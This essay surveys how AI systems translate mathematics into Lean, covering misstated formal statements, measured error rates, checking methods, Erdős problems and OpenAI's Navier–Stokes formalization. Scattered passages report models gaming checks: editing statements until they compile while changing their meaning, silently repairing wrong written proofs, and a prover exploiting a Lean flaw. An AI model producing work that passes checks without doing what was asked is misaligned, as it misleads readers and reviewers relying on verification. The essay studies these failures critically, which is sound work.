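Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem, a standard result of calculus, as their example. In English, it states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. With different letters, their first Lean version, A, reads:

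```
theorem max_A {S : Set ℝ} (hS : IsCompact S)
    (hne : S.Nonempty) {g : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hg : ContinuousOn g S) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ t ∈ S, g t ≤ g m
```

The last line means that S contains a point m where g(m) is at least as large as g(t) for every point t in S. This is what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

Version B leaves out `hne`, the assumption that S contains at least one point. The empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain anything, so B is false. Mohammad and Sheikh classify this as a dropped hypothesis, but the hypothesis is also missing from the English sentence, so B is the literal translation. A translator has to know the subject well enough to add assumptions the author left out.

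Version C keeps all the assumptions but swaps the order of "there is" and "for every" in the last line:

```
    ∀ t ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, g t ≤ g m
```

In C, each t may have its own m, and m = t always works, so C is true of any function on any set, continuous or not. Mohammad and Sheikh call C unrelated to the extreme value theorem. Strictly, C follows trivially from the theorem, because the maximum point in A works as m for every t.

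A third kind of error is an assumption that nothing can satisfy. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal statement required a number N to be the smallest period of a pattern, so it ruled out every smaller number as a period. In Lean, 0 counted as a period of any pattern, so no N could qualify and any conclusion could be proved from the assumption.

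Other errors come from definitions that differ from the textbook's. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook claim is meant only for invertible matrices, but Mathlib defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix to be zero. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every assumption but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false even though it looks just like the textbook's.

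Researchers who label such errors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that has the same image under T as V does and shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T, the set of vectors that T sends to zero. In the book, V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version omits this assumption, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider necessary. But the result holds without it, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise. The axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, guarantees that every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the kernel can serve as U.

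Mohammad and Sheikh are too lenient in one case. The original claim was that a homomorphism between groups is injective, meaning that it never sends two elements to the same place, if it sends only the identity to the identity. An AI system's formal version replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention, but it makes the claim false. One counterexample is the map from the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1}, where combining two elements gives the larger, that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. This map is a homomorphism and sends only 0 to 0, yet it sends both 1 and 2 to 1.

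The largest collection of corrected errors comes from *Formal Conjectures*, whose maintainers have fixed 291 misstatements and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of 291 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator changed the claim | 48% | A problem about graphs fixed the set of points first, instead of letting the solver choose it |
| The translator overlooked how Lean defines something | 35% | "All coefficients are odd" included the endless zeros above a polynomial's highest power, so no polynomial qualified |
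| The source relied on an unstated convention | 8% | The author meant "for all sufficiently large N", and the Lean version covered every N |
| Someone had copied the problem wrongly | 5% | "At most countably infinite" became "exactly countably infinite" |
| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 3% | A misplaced bracket took the limit of an equation instead of a fraction |
| The source was mathematically wrong | 0.3% | Erdős problem 728 |

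The table includes only errors that somebody noticed, so subtle ones are probably more common than it suggests. About one in seven of the listed errors came from the source text, so comparing the Lean code with the source would not have been enough to find them.

### Measured error rates

Mohammad and Sheikh report a pilot study of 400 outputs from an AI translator. In graduate-level analysis, 19 percent of its formal statements differed in meaning from the source. They don't name the translator, and their paper contains some slips (the benchmark table adds up to 2,132 pairs, but the text gives 2,183), so the figure is best treated as rough.

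Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2 percent) but passed for only 131 (57.7 percent).

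Three people then reviewed the 67 rejected statements without seeing the models' grades, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. An expert also read 70 of the statements that had passed and found three errors. If the remaining accepted statements had errors at the same rate, about 60 of the 198 statements that compiled, or 30 percent, were unfaithful.

Lean's error messages helped cause these mismatches in meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 compiled only 54 statements, and the judges rejected nine of them. With error messages alone, it compiled 203, and the judges rejected 76. The model got many more statements right, but it also used the messages to make statements compile without preserving their meaning. In one case, the textbook required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The formal version required this of only one loop,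 which is always possible because a loop may stay at one point.

Newer models do far better, and the 30 percent figure is clearly out of date for undergraduate mathematics. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the same statements, respectively. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found the translator at fault in only four. These results don't establish the models' true error rate, because Opus was reviewing its own work, the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in earlier outputs, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

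Research mathematics is harder to translate. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) covers 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, produced code that compiled for 61.8 percent of the problems but matched the intended theorem for only 11.2 percent, so more than four in five of the outputs that compiled were wrong. The risk of misstatement also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI systems on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk there as relatively low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, not long chains of definitions.

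Careful human review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. But an audit of 100 of its statements, drawn from solved problems and supporting facts, found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements could lead to a prover being credited with a result it hadn't proved.

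Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to check for defects in 13 versions of five benchmarks that developers use to compare AI provers. The programs raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems and certified a defect for 398 of the warnings, for example by finding a counterexample. These totals count a problem once for each version that contains it. Half of the certified defects were in one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared 199 statements as axioms, so a prover could "solve" them by citing them. FormalMath gives a better idea of how common misstatements are. It had 141 certified defects among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 percent, but this figure leaves out most changes of meaning because the programs could not certify them.

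Such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. When the researchers tested provers on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired weakened statements, the scores fell. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, so an overall score that looks reasonable may result from errors that cancel out.

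### What automatic tests can catch

If a trusted formal version of a theorem already exists, a program can try to prove that a new version is equivalent to it, meaning that each implies the other. This test allows for harmless differences in wording, but it has a serious flaw, because the program can prove the conclusion without using the assumption. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two facts in Mathlib, that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, which imply each other in this way. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are equivalent for the same reason. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful statement as one provably equivalent to what mathematicians would accept, so their definition counts C as faithful.

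Two unrelated formal statements can pass an equivalence check if a prover can prove each one outright. Better provers make this worse because they can prove more statements. The problem could inflate scores in studies such as *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025), which rated its translation system by having a language model prove equivalence in both directions.

Li and colleagues address this by restricting which proofs of equivalence count. An existing test, BEq+, limits the methods a prover may use, but it still accepted 54 of 100 mismatched pairs they had assembled to test such checks. Their own test accepts a proof only if it turns one statement into the other by small steps. A step may rearrange the logic, replace an expression with one that a Mathlib theorem equates to it, change variables, or weaken the claim in a few simple ways. Since weakening works in only one direction,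 the program must also find a chain of steps leading back.

This test accepted none of the 100 mismatched pairs. On a standard set of 1,303 pairs, all its acceptances were correct, but it missed about a third of the equivalent pairs. A language model can find more of the valid proofs, and Li and colleagues check each one by the same rules. With the best instructions they tried, this raised the share of equivalent pairs found in one set from 65 to 81 percent, still with no false acceptances. But if the trusted version contains a mistake, a translation that copies it will pass.

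*SHADOWBENCH* breaks each theorem into several formal statements that together amount to the intended claim, instead of relying on a single reference. A translation passes if it implies each of these statements and they jointly imply it. The results agreed with experts' verdicts 98.8 percent of the time. But somebody has to construct the statements, and the proofs that check them, in advance for every problem. That is practical for a benchmark of 178 problems but much less so for a stream of new papers.

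Translating a formal statement back into prose is a way to check it without a formal reference. One AI model describes the Lean code in English, and a person or another model compares the description with the original prose. However, a fluent translator may correct an error instead of reproducing it. Given a definition called `IsEven` that means "multiple of four", it may well write "even". Mohammad and Sheikh tested back-translation on statements into which they had mechanically introduced errors. At a setting that wrongly flagged 3 percent of the faithful statements, it caught 59 percent of the errors, but only 40 percent of those that involved a wrong type, such as natural numbers in place of integers.

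One test is to search for counterexamples, which are values that make the formal statement false. This would expose version B as soon as the search reached the empty set, but it could never expose C, which has no counterexamples. A related test is to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, which would catch the impossible period in CombiBench. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use both, and also search for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from a mathematician's, such as division by zero, which gives zero in Lean. A clean result means only that the program found nothing. To make such errors easier to catch, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* add small facts that test their definitions, and these now make up 36 percent of the collection's statements.

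Mohammad and Sheikh's own method resembles this practice. A language model generates claims that should or should not follow from the English sentence, and a program then tests whether each one follows from the Lean statement. The method caught 90 percent of the introduced errors, with the same 3 percent false-alarm rate. However, it can recognise a weak but true statement such as C only because its prover stops after 30 seconds. A stronger prover could prove the true claims without using C, and the test would no longer distinguish C from A.

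The most flexible test is to ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the prose. This test needs no reference and may detect any kind of error, but its reliability varies a lot between studies. Zhang and colleagues compared their two-judge rule with the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 59 translations by the Aristotle system. The rule matched the majority on 54 (91.5 percent), while LeanScorer, an existing rule based on a different model, matched it on 45.

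Mohammad and Sheikh measured agreement on 384 AI translations using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 between two experts and 0.58 between a model judge and the experts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested judges on 92 problems with unusually many known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. A person checking every warning would have had to reread most of the set.

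### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the AI system Aristotle a formal version of Erdős problem 124 from *Formal Conjectures*, and it produced a Lean proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted the result on the Lean community's forum on 30 November and asked whether it was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

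The problem concerns lists of whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for every such list, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

The answer depends heavily on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, there is a short proof. List all the powers in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base:

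1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

A known result, Brown's criterion, applies to any such list that starts with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of all the earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. To check this for a term a, consider the powers of a base d that are smaller than a. By the formula for a geometric series, they add up to at least

(a − 1)/(d − 1)

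Adding this over all the bases gives at least a − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The list therefore meets Brown's criterion, which solves the problem.

The harder version excludes 1 and any powers below an exponent chosen in advance. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. The short proof fails because the list no longer starts with 1. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this before Aristotle solved the weaker version.

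Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but the main error was in the published wording, which probably differed from the problem Erdős had in mind. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the Erdős problems website. It did contain an unintended extra assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof never used it. Comparing the code with the website could not have revealed the main error, and people who knew the literature had to explain why the problem had been so easy.

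*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording of the problem was vague and that the first AI proof, obtained by Kevin Barreto, settled only one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum then had to work out which reading was the real problem. On 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It could, and Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature.

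### Why misstatements collect among the solved problems

A small share of misstated problems can produce a large share of the apparent solutions, because a prover is more likely to solve the easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains 1,000 formalized open problems, of which 50 are misstated in a way that makes them easy:

| Formal statements | Number | Share solved | Solutions |
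|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated and easy | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Faithful | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4.9% | 49 |

Only 5 percent of the formal statements are wrong, but 30 of the 49 solutions (61 percent) answer the wrong question, even though all 49 have machine-checked proofs.

In general, let m be the share of statements that are misstated and easy, s the share of these that the prover solves, and r the share of the faithful ones that it solves. The share of solutions that answer the wrong question is

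ms / (ms + (1 − m)r)

The invented 2 percent is close to some real success rates. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the 68 vetted open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an earlier project in which AI systems and human experts screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. The project found five apparently new AI solutions and eight problems that somebody had already solved.

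The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found three weakened statements in 100, a little below the invented 5 percent. At 3 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, the prover would solve 18 misstated problems and about 19 faithful ones, so nearly half of its solutions would still be wrong. The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the statements, and report that inspecting the results mainly reveals misstatements.

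The proportion of wrong solutions falls as provers improve. A system that solved 20 percent of the faithful problems in the invented example would produce 190 real solutions, so the 30 wrong ones would be 14 percent of the total. But developers tend to move to harder collections when a prover starts doing well, and the success rate on faithful problems there is low again.

The selection effect also makes the errors easier to find. A person who reads only the 49 solved statements, less than a twentieth of the collection, will see 30 of the 50 misstatements. *Formal Conjectures* does something similar by requiring a manual inspection whenever a system settles an open conjecture. This approach works less well for training, where a system may solve thousands of problems before anyone inspects the statements.

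### Whether model judges replace human readers

A model judge could check all 1,000 statements before the prover starts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it misses 10 percent of the misstatements and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the faithful statements. That leaves five misstated problems and 855 faithful ones, and the prover solves three of the misstated problems and about 17 of the faithful ones. The share of wrong solutions drops from 61 to 15 percent. This is a large improvement for very little human work, but running the judge again is unlikely to find the misstatements it missed.

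A second judge, like a second proof checker, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, but they caution that this is not independent confirmation, because language models tend to make similar errors. A judge may even make the same mistake as the system that wrote the formal statement.

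A judge can also do harm if an AI system keeps revising its translation until the judge approves. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse what happens when developers add another check to such a loop. If the new check rejects a correct translation, the system continues revising and may end up with a wrong one that passes. Let w be the share of problems on which the original loop returned a wrong translation, and c the share on which it returned a correct one. If the new check misses a fraction u of the wrong translations and rejects a fraction v of the correct ones, then for the same sequence of drafts the new share of wrong translations lies between

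uw and w + cv

For example, suppose the original loop is wrong on 10 percent of problems and right on 70 percent, and the new check misses a fifth of the errors and rejects a tenth of the correct translations. The share of problems with wrong results could then fall to 2 percent or rise to 17 percent. If the check never rejected a correct translation, it could not raise that share.

The risk is greater when the judge's verdict is the reward in training. Li and colleagues warn that a translator trained against a judge that accepts unfaithful statements will learn to produce them, much as DeepSeek's prover learned to exploit an error in Lean. Independent checkers can recheck a proof by fixed rules, but there is no comparable way to recheck a judge's opinion. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) relied less on such opinions during training by using problems that already had a trusted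 formal version.

Human readers make mistakes too. Pairs of human reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 percent of the time on the translations that Zhang and colleagues' judges had rejected. The three reviewers scored the false statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Checks in Lean later showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. For routine statements, a good model judge may therefore be about as reliable as one human reader, and far cheaper.

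But developers know how reliable a model judge is only because people have checked a sample of its verdicts, and those measurements go out of date. GPT-5.2 was a useful judge of translations by older systems. For most of those systems, at least three-quarters of its rejections were real errors. When it judged GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the later review attributed more than nine in ten of its rejections to something other than a translation error. In one case it gave one model's translation a 10 and an essentially identical one from the other model a 2. Rejections become less reliable partly because better translators make fewer errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful statements and misses 10 percent of unfaithful ones, 79 percent of its rejections are right when 30 percent of the statements are wrong, but only 8 percent are right when 1 percent are wrong. Model judges therefore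 do most of the reading, but people still have to check the judges, and must do so again whenever the translators improve.

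## Whether a checked proof vouches for the paper it accompanies

If a formal statement matches the theorem in a paper and the kernel accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true. But a paper also contains lemmas, estimates and an argument that connects them, and the kernel has checked these only if the Lean code contains them too. AI developers often publish a written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem together, so readers can easily assume that the Lean proof translates the written one.

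Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks in formalizing a paper. In the first, an AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it finds any proof of the statement that Lean accepts. It can take ideas from the written proof but need not follow it. In the second, the system must translate the text itself, so that every definition, lemma and step in the Lean code matches its counterpart in the paper. Any proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, but only a translation of the text also tests the written argument.

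### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis and colleagues' simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that p(x) is not negative because neither factor is. Trying x = 0 exposes the first mistake, since p(0) is 1 but the product is −1. The second mistake is that x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative from −1 upwards.

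They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof that used the correct factorization. A Lean proof of this kind can be very short:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
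```

A literal translation would have put the wrong factorization in the line that begins with `have`. The tactic `ring`, which proves identities by multiplying out, would have failed there, and the author would have learned of the mistake. Instead, the model repaired the proof, and Lean's output doesn't show that the model changed anything.

A Lean proof can also leave out a correct argument. Another of their examples concerns the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a symmetric matrix A of real numbers, the trace of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean proof skipped this step and showed directly that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct, and the Lean one is simpler, but Lean would have accepted the same code even if the written proof had changed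 coordinates incorrectly.

Both outcomes follow from how the task defines success. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the statement, whether or not that proof follows the text. If the written proof contains an error, the system must depart from it to succeed.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how often models depart from a written proof when translating it into Lean. They took 744 competition and undergraduate problems with written proofs and made 2,637 small edits, such as changing a number, reversing a symbol, or deleting the reasoning behind a step but leaving its conclusion. One edit changed "rewrite 4 as 2²" to "rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge, a system designed to translate proofs, still wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

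Leaving out code that matched neither the edited nor the original version, four Lean provers and the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average of only 6.3 percent of the edits to numbers and symbols in proofs and restored the original in the rest. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were designed for translation, kept 41.8 percent and 26.1 percent. All seven systems followed edits to the theorem's statement more often than edits to its proof, which suggests that they treat the statement as the task and the proof as a hint. When Gui and colleagues deleted the reasoning behind a step, the systems usually filled the gap themselves.

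These rates don't carry over directly to research papers. The proofs were short, and the four provers were small models trained to prove theorems rather than translate text. Gui and colleagues' instructions also asked for code that compiles, which encourages a model to repair false steps because they cannot compile. But a company that wants to publish a checked proof alongside its paper also wants code that compiles.

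### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Different models produced the written proof and the Lean proof for OpenAI's September 2026 paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, an unreleased model found the solution in roughly 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it in another 17.

OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists two theorems about Navier–Stokes, both for every positive viscosity. In infinite space, some combination of a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force has no smooth solution with bounded energy that lasts forever. The same is true in a space that repeats periodically, even without the bounded-energy condition. These are two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium problem. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented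 in" the paper. That description is accurate, but it doesn't cover the paper's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the Lean code does not confirm the written proof. They accept that the code establishes the result, so neither theorem is in doubt, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages zero, and the solution φ of the equation

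(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

To bound the derivatives of φ up to order m, the paper uses bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean code needs them up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) as its frequency. Solving the equation divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which is never zero but can come close. This makes the wave larger by at most about one power of its frequency, and taking m derivatives of φ adds m more powers. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F remove m + 4 powers, so each wave contributes at most a constant times

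(1 + |k|)⁻³

These contributions have a finite sum, because the number of waves with frequency of size about s grows only in proportion to s. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma for summing terms with exponent −4, which requires one more derivative.

The paper's reasoning for the stronger estimate holds up when followed by hand, but readers have to check it themselves because the kernel accepted only the weaker version, with m + 5. The theorem does not depend on the stronger estimate, since the Lean proof uses only the weaker one. A mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate elsewhere, however, cannot cite the Lean code for it.

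The other mismatch is harder to assess. Lemma 10.5 states that two solutions of the same problem have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. Both proofs study w inside a region of radius R and have to bound the effect of π near its edge. The paper's bound is

(C/R) · [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]

and the bound in the Lean code is

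C · [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

Here B measures the size of w in the region, A measures how steeply w varies there, and C is a constant that does not depend on R. Bastounis and colleagues explain that the paper's bound does not follow directly from the Lean bound, because the paper limits B in terms of A but not A in terms of B. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

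The two proofs derive these bounds differently. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express pressure in terms of velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, but that case requires a limit on how steeply w varies, so its bound depends on A. A formal proof cannot rely on a citation alone, which may be why the model used the easier case.

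If the lemma is true, w is zero, the effect of the pressure is zero, and both bounds hold trivially. The kernel checked different steps from the paper's, so a referee would still have to read the paper to check whether the written steps prove its bound without assuming that w is zero.

Two examples from a paper of more than 120 pages do not show how common such mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find more, and think they are very likely in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which they have examined only briefly. They describe their manual comparison as delicate and slow, but GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes when they asked it about the relevant passage. They had led the model by telling it they suspected a mistranslation, though readers can check its answers against the paper and the code.

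Some mathematicians already treat a finished Lean check as a condition for announcing a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released three results on fluids in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished. Waiting for the check is a sensible way to avoid announcing a false theorem, but the written proof still needs a referee, because people will study it to learn the method. Bastounis and colleagues also worry that wrong written proofs could enter the training data of later AI systems.

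### What a worst-case result implies for ordinary papers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system could translate every piece of mathematical prose reliably. One obstacle is that a sentence may take for granted something that nobody has proved. In their example, an author chooses a polynomial equation that involves n and several other unknowns. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that

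(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the remark means something only if N exists. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, it doesn't, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Lean can still accept a translation of the remark. Its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N therefore becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the kernel confirms an identity about a number that the author didn't define.

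To avoid this, a translator has to determine whether N exists. That is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task no computer can perform, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equation has at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can determine for every polynomial whether N exists, even with the help of an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions of N make the task harder without limit.

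This theorem rules out a translator that translates every text correctly, but checking one paper doesn't require such a translator. A similar theorem rules out a program that determines, for every formal statement, whether it has a proof, yet AI systems still prove hard theorems. Human referees could not meet the standard either. They can check ordinary papers because mathematicians normally show that an object exists before using it, and referees can ask for a proof if one is missing. A translator could also make the existence of N an explicit assumption, or mark the gap with `sorry`.

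The theorem shows that no checker can verify faithful translation for all texts in the way a kernel can check all formal proofs. It doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper, because a computer can compare m + 4 with m + 5. The model just had no reason to keep the paper's version. How often translators fail on ordinary texts has to be measured.

A group at Meta autoformalized parts of 26 textbooks and reported 45,000 checked declarations in about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who inspected the code and found serious faults. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results Meta's system had proved in an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. These reports cover individual books,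 so they do not give an error rate for all 26. But Meta had checked, mainly with other AI systems, whether the translations matched the books, and the faults had passed that check.

### Counting the October 2026 release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release on 6 October 2026, describes the papers' Lean code as "formalizations of many of the proofs". The published figures count different things and do not support the conclusion that Lean had confirmed many of the papers, though readers could take the phrase to mean that.

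*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) counts the papers and the problems they address. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) adds the number of problems OpenAI gave the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports how much of the release has Lean code, as does Buzzard on Xena.

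| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Papers | Retraction Watch |
| 372 | Problems, some with several papers | Retraction Watch |
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model | TechSpot |
| 42% | Results with a complete Lean proof, apparently a share of the 372 problems (about 156) | Leech and colleagues |
| About 45% | Papers with some Lean code (about 325 of 722) | Xena |
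| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Xena |
| About 38 | Theorems among the 290 whose code does not state the paper's main result | Xena |
| 3 | Papers withdrawn because of one sign error | Retraction Watch |

Leech and colleagues describe the model as solving 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent, but that count includes partial solutions. By their own breakdown of OpenAI's figures, only 63 percent of the 372 have full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those the model attempted. Another 27 percent have solutions only in special cases.

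Of the 290 theorems with code, 38 (about 13 percent) have code that does not state the main result. For the other roughly 252, "checked in Lean" means that the main theorem is true, provided that the formal statement matches the written one. For the 38, the main theorem still depends on the written proof. The Lean code may verify an important step, as it does in the paper on Lech's conjecture, but a mistake after that step could still invalidate the proof. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a well-known problem in topology, also omits the main result.

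A label can also make the code seem to cover more than it does. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on Lance Fortnow's website to part of the release, gives a "Lean" badge to each family of papers that has a formalization. A family often contains more than one paper (the guide lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science), so a reader has to open the code to find out which paper it covers.

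OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch, the sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. There was only one error, and about 55 percent of the papers had no code, so even if code made no difference, an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have fallen in one without it.

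Readers have more reason to trust a theorem with a checked proof than one without. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release, which the guide quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The company planned to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so a paper may lack code because its formalization is unfinished. It may also lack code because a model tried to formalize the theorem and failed, which is more likely if the theorem is false.

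Papers with checked theorems can also need corrections. A sign error in a written proof would not stop a model from proving a true theorem in Lean by another route, as ChatGPT did with the cubic polynomial. Leech and colleagues counted 14 papers that OpenAI had repaired by 10 October, besides the three it withdrew, and consider this normal for research mathematics.

Readers who want to use a lemma from one of these papers need to know whether the code contains it in the same form. An earlier OpenAI release of ten results made this easier for the main theorems by including a file that, as noze describes, lists the name of the Lean theorem for each of twelve main results, its location and the axioms it uses. A similar index of the Navier–Stokes paper's lemmas would show readers that the closest match in the code to the estimate in Lemma 8.6 uses m + 5 derivatives. The authors could then either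 formalize the stronger estimate or put the weaker one in the paper and check that the rest of the written argument still works.

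## How much mathematics can be checked formally, and whether AI graders of written proofs would do instead

Authors can publish Lean code for every lemma in a paper only if they have the resources to produce and run it. The human labour this takes fell sharply in 2026, while the amount of code and computing grew. Mathematicians could do without the code by leaving proofs in prose and having an AI model grade them, if such graders were good enough.

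### What the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, wanted to see whether Claude could make any progress on a formal proof. Kevin Buzzard had started a multi-year community effort on the same theorem in 2024. Claude finished in 11 days, working largely on its own. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, an average of about 14 lines a second.

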